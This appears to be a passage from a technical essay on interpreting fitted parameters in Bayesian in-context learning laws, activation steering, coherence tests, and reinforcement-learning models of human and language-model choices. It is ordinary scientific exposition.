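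The harm done by repeated tokens also has more than one possible explanation. Pro's half-accuracy length for letter replacement was 12 with a four-letter alphabet, but 21 with 13 letters and 19 with 26. Raju and Netrapalli would expect errors to reinforce each other when the same few letters keep recurring. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) conjectures instead that models track their position in a text partly by matching the surrounding tokens, which fails when the same sequence occurs twice. An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by comparing two strings that have the same number of each letter, only one of which contains repeated sequences.

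## Priors fitted to in-context learning curves

Raju and Netrapalli chose between versions of their formula partly by which gave a sensible value of q. Arora and colleagues derived their law for in-context learning from Bayes' rule, so every parameter has a meaning before it is fitted. One parameter is the model's prior, the probability it assigns to a task before any examples.

### From Bayes' rule to a logistic curve

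Suppose a model considers two possibilities: the prompt comes from the task that the examples illustrate, or it comes from something else. Their prior probabilities are ρ₊ and ρ₋, which add up to 1. The first possibility gives each correct answer a probability of P₊, and the second gives it a lower probability, P₋. Each example therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the task by P₊/P₋, and after n examples the odds are

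(ρ₊/ρ₋) · (P₊/P₋)^n

The model's probability for the next correct answer is the average of P₊ and P₋, weighted by its updated beliefs. Arora and colleagues write this as

p(n) = [ρ₊·P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋·P₋^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₊·P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋·P₋^(Kn)]

The added 1 in the upper exponents stands for the answer being predicted. K is an efficiency coefficient that doesn't come from Bayes' rule. Arora and colleagues added it because an example can contain several tokens and some examples are more informative than others. The derivation treats all examples as identical.

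Dividing the top and bottom by ρ₊·P₊^(Kn) and rearranging gives

p(n) = P₋ + (P₊ − P₋) / (1 + e^(−(b + sn)))

b = ln(ρ₊/ρ₋)

s = K·ln(P₊/P₋)

This is an ordinary logistic curve in n, with floor P₋ and ceiling P₊. The offset b is the logarithm of the prior odds, and the slope s is the evidence each example adds. The formula for a two-hypothesis Bayesian learner is therefore the same as the formula for a rising logistic curve between two probabilities, so both fit any data equally well.

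The coin program from the first section, with its stored belief of 0.1, follows this curve exactly. P₊ is 1, P₋ is 0.5, K is 1, b is ln(1/9), or about −2.2, and s is ln 2, or about 0.69. Its forecast probability of heads passes the midpoint of 0.75 after just over three heads.

### Two priors for one curve

The logistic curve has four free numbers, and the law has four parameters (ρ₊, P₊, P₋ and K), so perfect data would determine all of them. But the data begin at n = 0, where the curve is already above its floor by ρ₊·(P₊ − P₋). Unless the prior is very small, the data don't reach the floor, and it has to be estimated from how the curve bends.

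Two quite different learners can then look almost the same. Both of these have a ceiling of 0.9:

| ρ₊ | P₋ | K | No examples | 5 examples | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.046 | 0.660 | 0.735 | 0.791 | 0.856 | 0.883 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.157 | 0.660 | 0.730 | 0.789 | 0.860 | 0.887 |

The two curves never differ by more than about half a percentage point, but the first learner's prior favours the task, the second's is neutral, and their efficiency coefficients (K) differ more than threefold. K is especially prone to error because the curve determines only s. K is calculated by dividing s by ln(P₊/P₋), so any error in the floor carries over to K.

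When the prior is very small, the floor is visible but the ceiling may not be. The first part of the curve is then approximately

P₋ + (P₊ − P₋)·(ρ₊/ρ₋)·e^(sn)

so it depends on the product of the curve's height and the prior odds. A curve that will rise by 0.8 from prior odds of 0.01 begins like one that will rise by 0.4 from prior odds of 0.02. A longer prompt would separate them. For an unobserved floor, a researcher could begin the prompt with examples of the opposite behaviour, which should push the model's belief down far enough to show where the curve starts.

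### Fits, forecasts and a known prior

Arora and colleagues first tested the law on small transformers trained on artificial text from five random sources of the same kind. Each source was used equally often, so a well-trained model should have a prior of 0.2 for each. They compared the law with a power law, a version of it that stays finite at n = 0, and an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of n. All three alternatives describe the negative logarithm of the probability. Errors below are percentages of the average probability, and the parameter counts are for all five sources together.

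| Formula | Parameters | Error on the whole curve | Error when forecasting from the first 5% of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian law | 16 | 2.79 | 4.93 |
| Power law | 15 | 2.74 | 6.21 |
| Bounded power law | 20 | 2.72 | 11.38 |
| Logistic in ln n | 20 | 2.68 | 8.14 |
| Bayesian law, all probabilities free | 31 | 2.69 | 18.20 |

The close fits show only that the models' behaviour is compatible with Bayesian updating. On seven larger Gemma and Llama models, the average errors were all between 16.0 and 16.8 per cent, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

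The shorter Bayesian law's advantage in these forecasts seems to come from having fewer free parameters, not from Bayes' rule. In the full law, shown in the last row of the table, each source can assign a different probability to each other source's text. This version is closer to the original theory, but its forecasts were the worst. The shorter version does better because Arora and colleagues set many of those probabilities equal, and another way of setting them equal gave an error of 6.03, about the same as the power law. The advantage also disappeared with more data, as the power law had a slightly lower average error when given the first 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the points.

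Recovering a known prior is a better test, because it compares a fitted parameter with something other than the curve. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly uniform, as they should have been. K also increased when the examples were longer and so more informative. But a uniform prior is easy to recover. The five priors must add up to 1, so if the five sources produce similar curves, each fitted prior will be near 0.2 whatever the model is doing. A harder test would use the sources in unequal proportions, such as 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent, and check whether the fitted priors match.

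### What post-training changes

Developers usually train a language model further after pretraining, partly to suppress unwanted behaviour. Arora and colleagues used their law to ask whether this training removes the model's knowledge of a behaviour (P₊) or only makes the model less likely to show it (ρ₊).

In the artificial setting, a small amount of further training on text from one source shifted the models' prior strongly towards that source but changed the per-example probabilities little. Larger amounts changed both, and larger models needed more training before their priors shifted. A second method, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, changed the per-example probabilities of every source, even the preferred one. All the formulas fitted worse after post-training, with errors two and a half to three times as large, so these parameter values are less reliable than those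 from pretraining.

Arora and colleagues tested a real model by comparing the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the version trained to follow instructions. When the prompt contained enough examples of a behaviour that this training had suppressed, the behaviour returned. The law easily accounts for this, since steadily growing evidence eventually outweighs even a very low prior, provided it is above zero. They take the comparison as further evidence that such training only changes the prior.

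The paper's fitted values don't support the word "merely". On three personality questionnaires, the ceilings were between 0.53 and 0.63 for the base model and between 0.98 and 1.00 for the trained one, while K was 2.4 to 4.2 times lower after training. On a test of logical reasoning, K rose from 0.03 to 1.54. Errors in the floor may have caused some of these changes in K through the fit. The return of the suppressed behaviours does show that the training had not erased them, but the raw curves are enough for that conclusion.

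### Steering as a change of prior

A fitted prior would be more convincing if researchers could change the prior alone and see only the matching parameter change. This would test selective influence, as adding the inhibitor does in the first section's drug example.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tried this with activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to a network's internal activity. They asked models yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a given statement. The prompt contained example answers that a person with a certain personality trait would give. To find the direction for a trait, the researchers averaged the network's activity over answers that matched the trait and subtracted the average over answers that didn't. They then added a multiple, m, of this direction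 to the activity at one layer.

Their formula for the log odds of a matching answer is

log odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

where N is the number of examples. Steering adds a·m to the prior log odds b, and the last term is the evidence from the examples. With α = 0 the evidence grows in proportion to N, as in the Bayesian law with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1. Bigelow and colleagues did not derive α from Bayes' rule. They included it because earlier studies had found that the loss on successive examples falls as a power law, and adding up terms proportional to n^(−α) gives a total proportional to N^(1−α).

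For example, let b be −4, γ be 0.8 and α be 0.5. A matching answer then has a probability of 0.018 without examples and 0.5 at N = 25. Steering that adds 1 to the log odds lowers the number of examples needed for an even chance to about 14, and steering that subtracts 1 raises it to about 39. Stronger evidence, with γ at 1.07, could also lower the number to about 14, but the probability without examples would stay at 0.018 instead of rising to 0.047, as it does when adding 1 changes only the prior. On a plot of log odds against N^(1−α), changing the prior gives parallel lines, while changing the use of evidence gives lines that fan out from one point.

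The researchers tested 25 prompt lengths of up to 128 examples and 33 steering strengths. They fitted the formula to the results at some strengths and used it to predict the results at the others. Averaged over five traits, the correlation between predicted and observed probabilities was 0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 70B also reached 0.98. The formula predicted the number of examples needed to reach a probability of 50% almost as well, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97 for the three smaller models.

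These results support the additive formula, but the prediction test was not very demanding. Between −1 and 1 the steering strengths were only 0.1 apart, so the data used for fitting usually included strengths just above and just below the one being predicted. A correlation is also high whenever probabilities range from near 0 to near 1 and the formula puts them in the right order. To test for parallel lines directly, one could add a term in m·N^(1−α) and check whether its coefficient is close to zero.

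### A shift that any logistic curve would show

Even perfectly parallel lines would not show that a network compares hypotheses. A network computes the probabilities of "yes" and "no" by applying a logistic function to the difference between their scores, so anything that adds a fixed amount to that difference shifts the curve as a change of prior would. A program could count the examples, raise the count to a power, add a number typed in by the user and apply a logistic function to the total. It would pass the test perfectly without comparing any hypotheses.

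A general push towards "yes", the simplest version of this objection, would not have raised the share of matching answers, because the matching answer was "yes" for half of the statements and "no" for the other half. The added direction must therefore combine with the content of the statement before it affects the answer. It may still act as a bias towards a certain kind of reply, and the curves do not distinguish such a bias from a belief about which personality the prompt calls for.

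The parameter b is also easier to observe than the word "prior" suggests. When N and m are both 0, the log odds equal b, so b is the model's answer before any examples, expressed as log odds. Fixing the floor at 0 and the ceiling at 1 removes the ambiguity in the earlier table, but it does so by assuming that answers directly reflect beliefs.

Better evidence would come from manipulating the other half of the formula. Bigelow and colleagues assume that each hypothesis loses support in proportion to the number of examples that contradict it, but every example in their prompts matched the trait. If a quarter of the examples had the wrong answer, the net evidence should grow half as fast. γ should then halve, while a, b and α stay the same. The counting program would fail this test, because it counts all examples alike. (A program that subtracted mismatches from matches would pass, so the test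 would be evidence for the weighing of evidence and not specifically for Bayes' rule.)

Other results limit the interpretation. At large steering strengths, the answers approached chance instead of certainty. One model, Phi-4-mini, showed no clear response to steering. Steering usually worked at only one or a few layers, which the researchers found by trying them.

Part of α may come from averaging, since the researchers fitted probabilities averaged over 100 random prompts for each condition. Suppose the log odds start at −3 in every prompt, then rise by 0.3 per example in half of the prompts and by 0.1 in the other half. Between 10 and 40 examples, the evidence in every prompt grows fourfold. But the log odds of the average probability have risen by 2.2 at 10 examples and by 4.9 at 40, which is 2.2 times as much. A fit to those two points would give an α of about 0.43, though α is 0 in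 every prompt. Fitting prompts separately would show how much of the discount comes from the model rather than from averaging.

### Bayesian accounts of training

A model's prior presumably comes from its training. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar formula to training, to explain which way of learning from examples a small transformer ends up with.

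In one of the three settings, a network sees balls drawn from one of D urns and predicts the next ball. It can memorize the training urns and infer which one the balls came from, or it can estimate the proportions from the balls themselves, which also works for new urns. Both strategies are Bayesian but have different priors. The first gives probability only to the D training urns, and the second spreads it over all possible urns. With eight kinds of ball and three red balls among the first eight drawn, the second strategy gives the next ball a (3 + 1)/(8 + 8) = 1/4 chance of being red.

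Wurgaft and colleagues model the network's predictions as a weighted average of the two strategies. After N training steps, the log odds of memorising over generalising are

η = γ·N^(1−α)·ΔL − ΔK^β

where ΔL is the advantage of memorising in average loss. ΔK^β is shorthand for the extra complexity of memorising: the complexity of each strategy, raised to the power β, enters a difference with a constant factor. Early in training the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. As N grows, the advantage in loss can overtake it, and the network then starts to memorise. More urns make memorising more complex and so delay the change. If α is 0.5, doubling the complexity term while ΔL stays the same makes the change come four times as late.

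The formula has three fitted parameters (α, β and γ) for the 11 training runs in each setting. For linear regression, its predictions matched the network's with a mean R² of 0.97. This formula is more constrained than the one for steering because only the exponents and a scaling factor were fitted. The researchers calculated the losses directly and estimated the complexities by compressing each strategy's code and data.

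Still, nothing here implies that the network stores a number for its preference for simplicity. Wurgaft and colleagues call their approach rational analysis, which explains a learner's behaviour as the best response to its data under certain constraints. In Marr's terms, this is an account of what the network computes and why. β behaves like an effective parameter. Its fitted value fell as the network's layers became wider, as expected if wider networks can implement complex strategies more easily. To conclude that width selectively influences β, we would also need α and γ to stay about the same.

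Some researchers had called the generalising strategy non-Bayesian because it is not the best strategy for the training urns. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that it is Bayesian under a different prior, so whether in-context learning counts as Bayesian depends on the prior one assumes. That is reasonable, but it makes the Bayesian reading hard to refute unless some behaviour would be inconsistent with every prior.

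### Coherence tests

Some behaviour is inconsistent with Bayes' rule whatever the prior. If the order of the data carries no information, as with repeated tosses of one coin, a Bayesian learner's predictions can't depend on the order. Its forecast also can't change on average when it updates on further data sampled from its own predictions. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, built tests on this second requirement, called the martingale property.

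Suppose a learner has seen 30 heads in 50 tosses and started out considering every bias of the coin equally likely. It now forecasts heads with probability 31/52, or about 0.596. If it then generates a toss from this forecast, heads raises the forecast to 32/53 and tails lowers it to 31/53. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by the probabilities of heads and tails, is exactly 31/52. If a learner's forecasts drift on average while it generates its own data, it is treating its guesses as new information.

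Falck and colleagues gave six models from the Llama 2, Mistral and GPT families artificial data of this kind and let them continue it. After seeing 50 coin tosses, most models passed the test over the next 25 tosses they generated, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 generated tosses, more of them drifted. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, all but GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models was not Bayesian, but acknowledged that small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of making an error at each step, it has a 22 per cent chance of making at least one within 25 steps and a 63 per cent chance within 100.

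Such failures don't refute the fitted laws, because the laws themselves can violate the martingale property. For example, when the coin program gives a two-headed coin and a fair coin equal odds, it forecasts heads with probability 0.75. With K = 0.5, a head multiplies the odds in favour of the two-headed coin by √2 instead of 2, while a tail still rules that coin out. The average forecast after one generated toss is then 0.72, so the forecast drifts even though the program follows the Bayesian law perfectly. Only K = 1 is coherent here, because each toss is the whole example. In the fits to Llama 3.1 8B, 11 of the 12 values of K were below 1. Unless averaging or a wrongly estimated floor explains these values, the model uses less of the evidence than Bayes' rule requires, and a low K measures its incoherence.

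Later work mostly measures how far models depart from Bayes' rule. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, measure how much the order of examples reduces prediction accuracy, instead of treating any effect of order as a refutation of the Bayesian account. They trace the effect to positional encoding, which represents each token's position. The models' predictions were closer to those of a Bayesian learner than to a rule that copies the observed frequencies, especially when there were few examples. This supports a prior in the weak sense that something besides the data shapes early predictions. Most learning curves average over orders, so a curve can look Bayesian even if the predictions for each individual prompt do not.

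*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) studies a model's full predicted distribution rather than generated samples, because changes in belief are hard to separate from sampling artefacts. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran and colleagues (2025) found that larger and more capable models revised their stated probabilities more consistently with the theorem. But *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), which correlates models' changes in belief with the changes that Bayes' rule requires, found that consistency deteriorated over long interactions. In the early rounds, the models' internal beliefs followed the rule better than their stated beliefs did.

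That correlation, like a free K, misses updates that are too small or too large by a constant factor. A model that always moves its log odds half as far as it should would still have a correlation of 1. Position can also matter in ways that neither K nor α represents. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) cites evidence that models weight examples differently depending on their position in the prompt.

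### Looking for the belief in the activations

To find out whether a model represents a belief, researchers have to look at its internal activity. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) did this in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, using small transformers trained from scratch on three tasks of the same kind, such as predicting the rolls of three differently loaded dice. Since they knew how each die was loaded, they could calculate the exact posterior (the probability of each die given the rolls so far).

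Averaging the network's activity over many long sequences for each die, then subtracting the overall average, gave a task vector for that die. In shorter sequences, the activity was close to a mixture of the three task vectors, with weights that added up to 1. These weights closely followed the exact posterior as rolls accumulated. The weights were not fitted to the network's predictions, so this is much stronger evidence for an internal belief than a learning curve can give.

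The researchers then replaced the weights with random ones and compared the network's predictions with the forecasts that the new weights implied. They measured the gap by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For dice, the divergence fell from 0.11 without the intervention to 0.03 with it. In a second setting, where each token depends on the one before, it fell from 0.23 to 0.06. It stayed between 0.14 and 0.20 when the researchers swapped the task vectors' labels or rotated the vectors within their plane. The network's predictions therefore depend on the particular mixture, not just on the general region where its activity lies.

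This belief covers only part of what the network can do. When Yan and colleagues trained networks on many more tasks, the networks also learned to handle new ones, using activity almost at right angles to the task vectors. In the dice setting, removing the task-vector component greatly reduced performance on the main training tasks but eliminated only 12 per cent of the network's gain from context on new tasks. Removing the component at right angles eliminated 96 per cent of the gain on new tasks and 4 per cent on the main ones. A single prior fitted to such a network's curve could therefore blend two processes, much as Wurgaft and colleagues' weighted average does.

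Evidence from large pretrained models is weaker. Yan and colleagues applied their method to Llama 3.1 8B with the data that Bigelow and colleagues had used for personality traits. The weight on a personality rose from 1/3 to 0.95 as up to 128 of its statements were added to the prompt. There is no exact posterior to compare this with, and the researchers did not intervene on the model. The starting value is also uninformative if it is an average over the three personalities, because the prompt without statements is the same for all three and weights that add up to 1 must average 1/3.

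Intervening matters because a network may not use all the information that researchers can read from its activity. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026), a simple classifier identified the current task from the activity of Llama 3.2 3B with perfect accuracy. Yet replacing that activity at a single position never made the model switch tasks, at any of its 28 layers. Replacing it at the answers of all the examples at once, about 30 per cent of the way through the network, made the model switch in 96 per cent of cases when the two tasks had compatible answer formats. The information that controls the task may therefore be spread over the prompt, in which case a classifier applied to one position would not show how the network uses it.

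*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) finds a causal effect in a language model that learns the layout of a graph from its prompt. Adding the difference between the model's grid and ring activity while it processed ring prompts moved its predictions about 45 per cent of the way towards those for a grid. Adding random directions of the same length had almost no effect. In a related experiment, transplanted activity also favoured connections that the altered prompt had never shown, which suggests that the model does more than replay remembered steps. These results don't establish that the strength of the direction follows a posterior.

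None of these experiments compares a prior fitted to a learning curve with one estimated from the internal activity that produced the curve. A researcher could do this by training a small transformer on three dice that appear in 60, 30 and 10 per cent of sequences, fitting the Bayesian law to its predictions, and estimating the weights on its task vectors. The prior should be easiest to see at the start of a sequence, but the mixture of task vectors fits least well there. The researcher would therefore have to take the weights from a few rolls later and subtract the known evidence. If the fitted priors and the corrected weights were both near 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and changing the weights moved the fitted priors by the amount the law predicts, the prior would be a quantity that the network uses.

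## Learning rates fitted to choices by people and language models

Nobody has yet compared a fitted prior with the internal activity behind it, but researchers have come closer with a different account of learning. Psychologists have fitted it to human choices for decades, and one group has searched a large language model for the quantities it describes. The account comes from reinforcement learning, the study of learning from rewards. (The language models here learn from rewards in context, not in training.)

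Suppose a person repeatedly opens one of two boxes, X and Y, and sometimes finds a coin. The learner keeps an estimated value V for each box and, after opening one, updates that box's value:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here r is the reward (1 for a coin, 0 for nothing) and r − V is the prediction error. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the latest reward. A second rule turns the values into a choice:

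P(X) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_X − V_Y)))

The inverse temperature β sets how reliably the learner picks the box with the higher value. If β is 0, the choices are random. Three trials with α = 0.2 and β = 3 might go like this:

| Trial | Chance of choosing X | Choice | Reward | Prediction error | V_X afterwards | V_Y afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | X | 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.646 | X | 0 | −0.20 | 0.16 | 0 |
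| 3 | 0.618 | Y | 1 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The probability of these three choices is 0.500 × 0.646 × 0.382, or 0.123. Researchers can fit α and β to a person's choices by maximum likelihood. Wilson and Collins (2019) write in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* that such fits let researchers "probe the algorithms underlying behavior", which is an internal reading.

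### Parameter recovery

A learner with half the learning rate and twice the inverse temperature (α = 0.1 and β = 6), given the same choices and rewards, has a 0.646 probability of choosing X on the second trial and 0.632 on the third. The probability of all three choices is 0.119. Three trials are too few to distinguish the two learners, and thirty might also be too few.

Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits*, write the value, multiplied by β, as a weighted sum of past rewards. A reward that is k updates old has the weight

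αβ(1 − α)^k

The newest reward therefore has a weight of αβ, which is 0.6 for both learners. Apart from its role in this product, the learning rate affects only how quickly older rewards lose their influence, which is by 20 per cent per update for the first learner and 10 per cent for the second. This difference can show up in longer sessions. After ten rewarded choices of X in a row, the first learner would choose X again with probability 0.94 and the second with probability 0.98.

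Researchers use parameter recovery to check whether a planned experiment can separate the two parameters. They simulate a learner with known values, such as α = 0.2 and β = 3, fit the simulated choices as if they came from a person, and compare the estimates with the true values. They repeat this over a range of values. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* did so for learning rates from 0.01 to 0.99 and inverse temperatures from 1 to 36. Recovery was good unless the inverse temperature was very low, because choices are then nearly random and contain little information about the values behind them.

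Parameter recovery checks practical identifiability and the fitting code, but not the formula. As *A tutorial on fitting joint models of M/EEG and behavior* explains, it can show that results are self-consistent "whether or not the model is reflective of reality". Suppose a person keeps a running average of each box's rewards. A box's tenth outcome moves its average by a tenth of the prediction error and its hundredth by a hundredth, so the person has no fixed learning rate. A fit would still return a single rate, probably a lower one for a longer session, and a recovery test with simulated fixed-rate learners would not reveal the problem.

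Even on a single task, people's estimates are only moderately stable. *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters* tested 47 people twice on a choice between four options and found a reliability of 0.60 for the learning rate after rewards and 0.63 after punishments, where 1 would be perfect. *Reliability of gamified reinforcement learning in densely sampled longitudinal assessments* found 0.23 for wins and 0.53 for losses. *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research* found that sensitivity to outcomes, which has the same function as β, rose almost threefold between the first session and the third day, while the learning rate for rewards fell. Practice may have changed both, but the trade-off between the parameters could produce a similar pattern.

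### The same people on three tasks

In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) gave 291 people aged 8 to 30 three learning tasks in one session. They analysed data from the 247 who performed well enough on all three. In the first task, participants learned which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred. A correct answer earned a point 70 per cent of the time and a wrong one 30 per cent. In the second, one of two boxes gave a coin 75 per cent of the time and the other never did, and the boxes swapped roles without warning. In the third, participants learned which of three keys went with each picture, and the feedback was always accurate.

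| Average fitted value | Butterflies | Switching boxes | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate after a reward | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| Learning rate after no reward | 0 by assumption | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Choice noise (1/β) | 0.095 | 0.33 | not comparable |

These values differed more between tasks than between people doing the same task. Eckstein and colleagues also tested whether people kept their rank across tasks, with fast learners on one task also being fast on the others. They predicted each parameter from its counterpart in another task, controlling for age. A coefficient of 1 would mean perfect agreement. For choice noise, the coefficient was 0.28 between butterflies and boxes and 0.19 between butterflies and pictures. For the learning rate after a reward, it was 0.13 and 0.23, respectively. Between boxes and pictures, the two least similar tasks, neither parameter showed detectable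 agreement.

The learning rate after no reward was the least consistent between the two tasks. People with a high rate on the box task tended, if anything, to have a low one on the picture task. On the box task the rate fell during childhood to a minimum at about age 13 to 15, while on the picture task it rose into early adulthood. A study using only one of these tasks would therefore have supported a conclusion about how children learn from failure that the other task contradicts.

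Noisy estimates could also have lowered the agreement. To check, Eckstein and colleagues simulated people who used the same parameters in all three tasks, then fitted the simulated choices in the same way as the real ones. The simulated people's parameters predicted each other across tasks in every case. Agreement was significantly lower in real people for most parameters and pairs of tasks. The two exceptions were the learning rate after a reward between butterflies and boxes, and choice noise between butterflies and pictures.

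If a fitted learning rate is a property of a person, it should carry over to a new task. If it doesn't, it depends on the task as well as the person, and nobody can use it to predict what the person will do elsewhere. Eckstein and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot measure an individual's "intrinsic learning rate".

But the three formulas also differed. In the box formula, each outcome updated both boxes, in opposite directions. The picture formula included a separate working memory that could store a correct answer after one trial, so the 0.07 may describe only the remaining slow learning. The butterfly formula had no such memory, and people with a higher learning rate in the butterfly task tended to have a larger working memory as estimated by the picture formula. The butterfly learning rate therefore probably included some effect of memory. Eckstein and colleagues say that they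 couldn't fit one formula to all three tasks without making it too simple for some or too complex for others, so their data can't separate the effect of the task from that of the formula.

The link between parameters and behaviour did carry over between tasks. People with a higher learning rate after a reward repeated rewarded choices more often in both the butterfly and box tasks. People with a higher learning rate after no reward repeated unrewarded choices less often in both the box and picture tasks. This supports reading the parameter as a summary that describes the same kind of behaviour in each task, while the behaviour itself depends on the task.

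### Should a learning rate stay the same?

One reply is that a good learner should change its rate. A coin from one of the switching boxes proves that this box is currently the right one, so a strong reaction makes sense. An empty box is weaker evidence. Someone who is 95 per cent sure that a box is the right one should still be 83 per cent sure after finding it empty once and 54 per cent sure after finding it empty twice (ignoring the chance of a swap in between). In the picture task, however, a single failure proves that the key was wrong.

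The results partly fit this reply. A higher learning rate after no reward went with better performance on the pictures and worse performance on the boxes. The average rates are harder to explain. They were 0.62 on the boxes, where people should react less to one failure, and 0.03 on the pictures, where they should react more. The extra memory in the picture formula may explain this, but if so, the two rates aren't comparable. Eckstein and colleagues also report that the rates best suited to the boxes appeared at intermediate ages, while on the other two tasks the rates became steadily better suited with age.

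If people do adapt their learning rate, the stable property would be the rule they use to set it. A researcher could look for this rule by changing one feature of a task, such as how often the boxes swap, while keeping the formula fixed. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* varied how often the reward probabilities changed and how noisy the outcomes were. The fitted inverse temperature, β, was lower when outcomes were noisier but didn't depend on how often the probabilities changed. So β isn't a fixed property of the person either, although estimates of choice noise agreed somewhat better across Eckstein's tasks than learning rates did.

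In *Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control Individuals*, Pike and Robinson (2022) combined 27 studies with 3,085 participants and found that no single parameter appeared in all of them. A conventional analysis suggested that patients had a lower inverse temperature than controls but a similar learning rate for punishments. Pike and Robinson then used each participant's fitted parameters to simulate choices on five standard tasks, and refitted those choices with a common set of formulas. After refitting, the difference in inverse temperature almost vanished, and patients had a slightly higher learning rate for punishments than controls.

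They suggest that therapists should focus more on how patients change their behaviour after a bad outcome and less on how bad it feels. That seems premature, because the simulation assumes that people would use the same parameters on tasks they never did, and the three-task experiment gives good reason to doubt this.

### Language models choosing between two options

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) fitted the two rules from the start of this section to DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5. Each language model chose between two planets 100 times per run, with 200 runs per condition. As with people, the fitted learning rates varied with the task. They were between 0.09 and 0.22 when both planets gave a reward a quarter of the time, and between 0.17 and 0.33 when one gave a reward three quarters of the time.

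The fitted inverse temperature, β, was almost always just below 5, the highest value the researchers allowed. They interpret this as "genuine over-determinism", but the formula seems not to fit the models' choices. A planet that gives a reward a quarter of the time has an average value of about 0.25. If β is 5 and the other planet's value is zero, a learner would switch on roughly one trial in five. At the most deterministic sampling settings, DeepSeek and Gemini switched after 3 per cent of losses and almost never after wins. The formula would need a β of about 14 to produce the 3 per cent rate. The models also nearly always chose planet X on the first trial, when the formula gives both planets an even chance. A habit of repeating choices and a preference for the first option would explain both facts. Wang and colleagues propose adding a habit of repeating choices to the formula to test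 whether the models' choices are really as deterministic as the near-limit values of β suggest.

Experimenters can test β in language models in a way they can't in people, because they can set the sampling temperature, which is one source of choice noise. The temperature divides the differences between the scores of possible tokens, so doubling it should halve β. When Wang and colleagues raised it from 1 to 2, the fitted β stayed above 4.98 in five of six cases. If the true β was above 10 at temperature 1, the cap on fitted values would have hidden the change. Repeating the fits without a cap, and with a term for habit, would show whether β tracks the temperature.

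### Prediction errors inside Llama

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for the variables of a slightly richer formula inside Llama 3 70B. In Q-learning, the learner keeps a value Q for each action in each situation, and its prediction error includes what the next situation promises:

δ = r + γ·max Q(next) − Q(current)

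Q(current) ← Q(current) + αδ

The discount γ sets how much future rewards count, and δ is the temporal-difference error. If γ = 0, this is the earlier rule.

In the first task, Llama chose left or right to reach an apple or an orange, then made a second choice. Only the second choice earned points. Suppose a learner values going left at 5 and the best choice at the apple at 8. With a discount factor γ = 0.99, going left produces an error of 7.92 − 5 = 2.92, and with a learning rate α = 0.1 its value rises to 5.29. Llama played 100 games of 30 rounds, with random choices in the first seven rounds, and often found the best strategy. Q-learning described Llama's choices better than a version with γ = 0, giving a typical game's choices about 3.9 times the probability. A rule that only repeated earlier choices described them worse than chance.

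To search Llama's activity, Demircan and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. Llama represents each token at each layer by 8,192 numbers, and a single number rarely stands for one thing. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite such a vector h as a combination of a few features from a large set. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(Σz)²

where z are the strengths of the features, none of them negative, and ĥ is the vector rebuilt from them. The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. The second penalises active features, so most stay at zero. The researchers trained a separate autoencoder for each of Llama's 80 layers, then checked which features rose and fell with the errors of a Q-learning program.

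The feature that best matched the error, in layer 34, had a correlation of 0.58 with it, so the two shared about a third of their variation. Its activity jumped when the rewards or the route to the fruit changed unexpectedly. When the researchers set this feature to zero, Llama earned fewer points and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Setting the layer's least correlated feature to zero didn't make the choices look less like Q-learning. Multiplying the error feature by −10 weakened the traces of both errors and values in later layers.

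This is much better evidence than a behavioural fit because it comes from changing the activity itself, as activation steering does. The control is rather weak, though, because a feature with almost no correlation to the error might have little effect of any kind. A fairer control would be an equally active feature that tracks something related, such as the latest reward.

Two more tasks gave similar results. In one, Llama read the moves of Q-learning programs in a five-by-five grid and predicted their next moves. Its predictions were worse when the prompt contained random rewards. Removing four error features, each with a correlation of at least 0.75, also made them worse, but removing control features had little effect. The other task had no rewards. Llama read a random walk through 15 linked words and predicted the next word. The best possible accuracy was 25 per cent, and removing one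 error feature lowered Llama's accuracy from 24.3 to 18.9 per cent. Features in this task matched the errors of a temporal-difference learner (0.60) much better than the surprise of a learner that only counts transitions (0.18).

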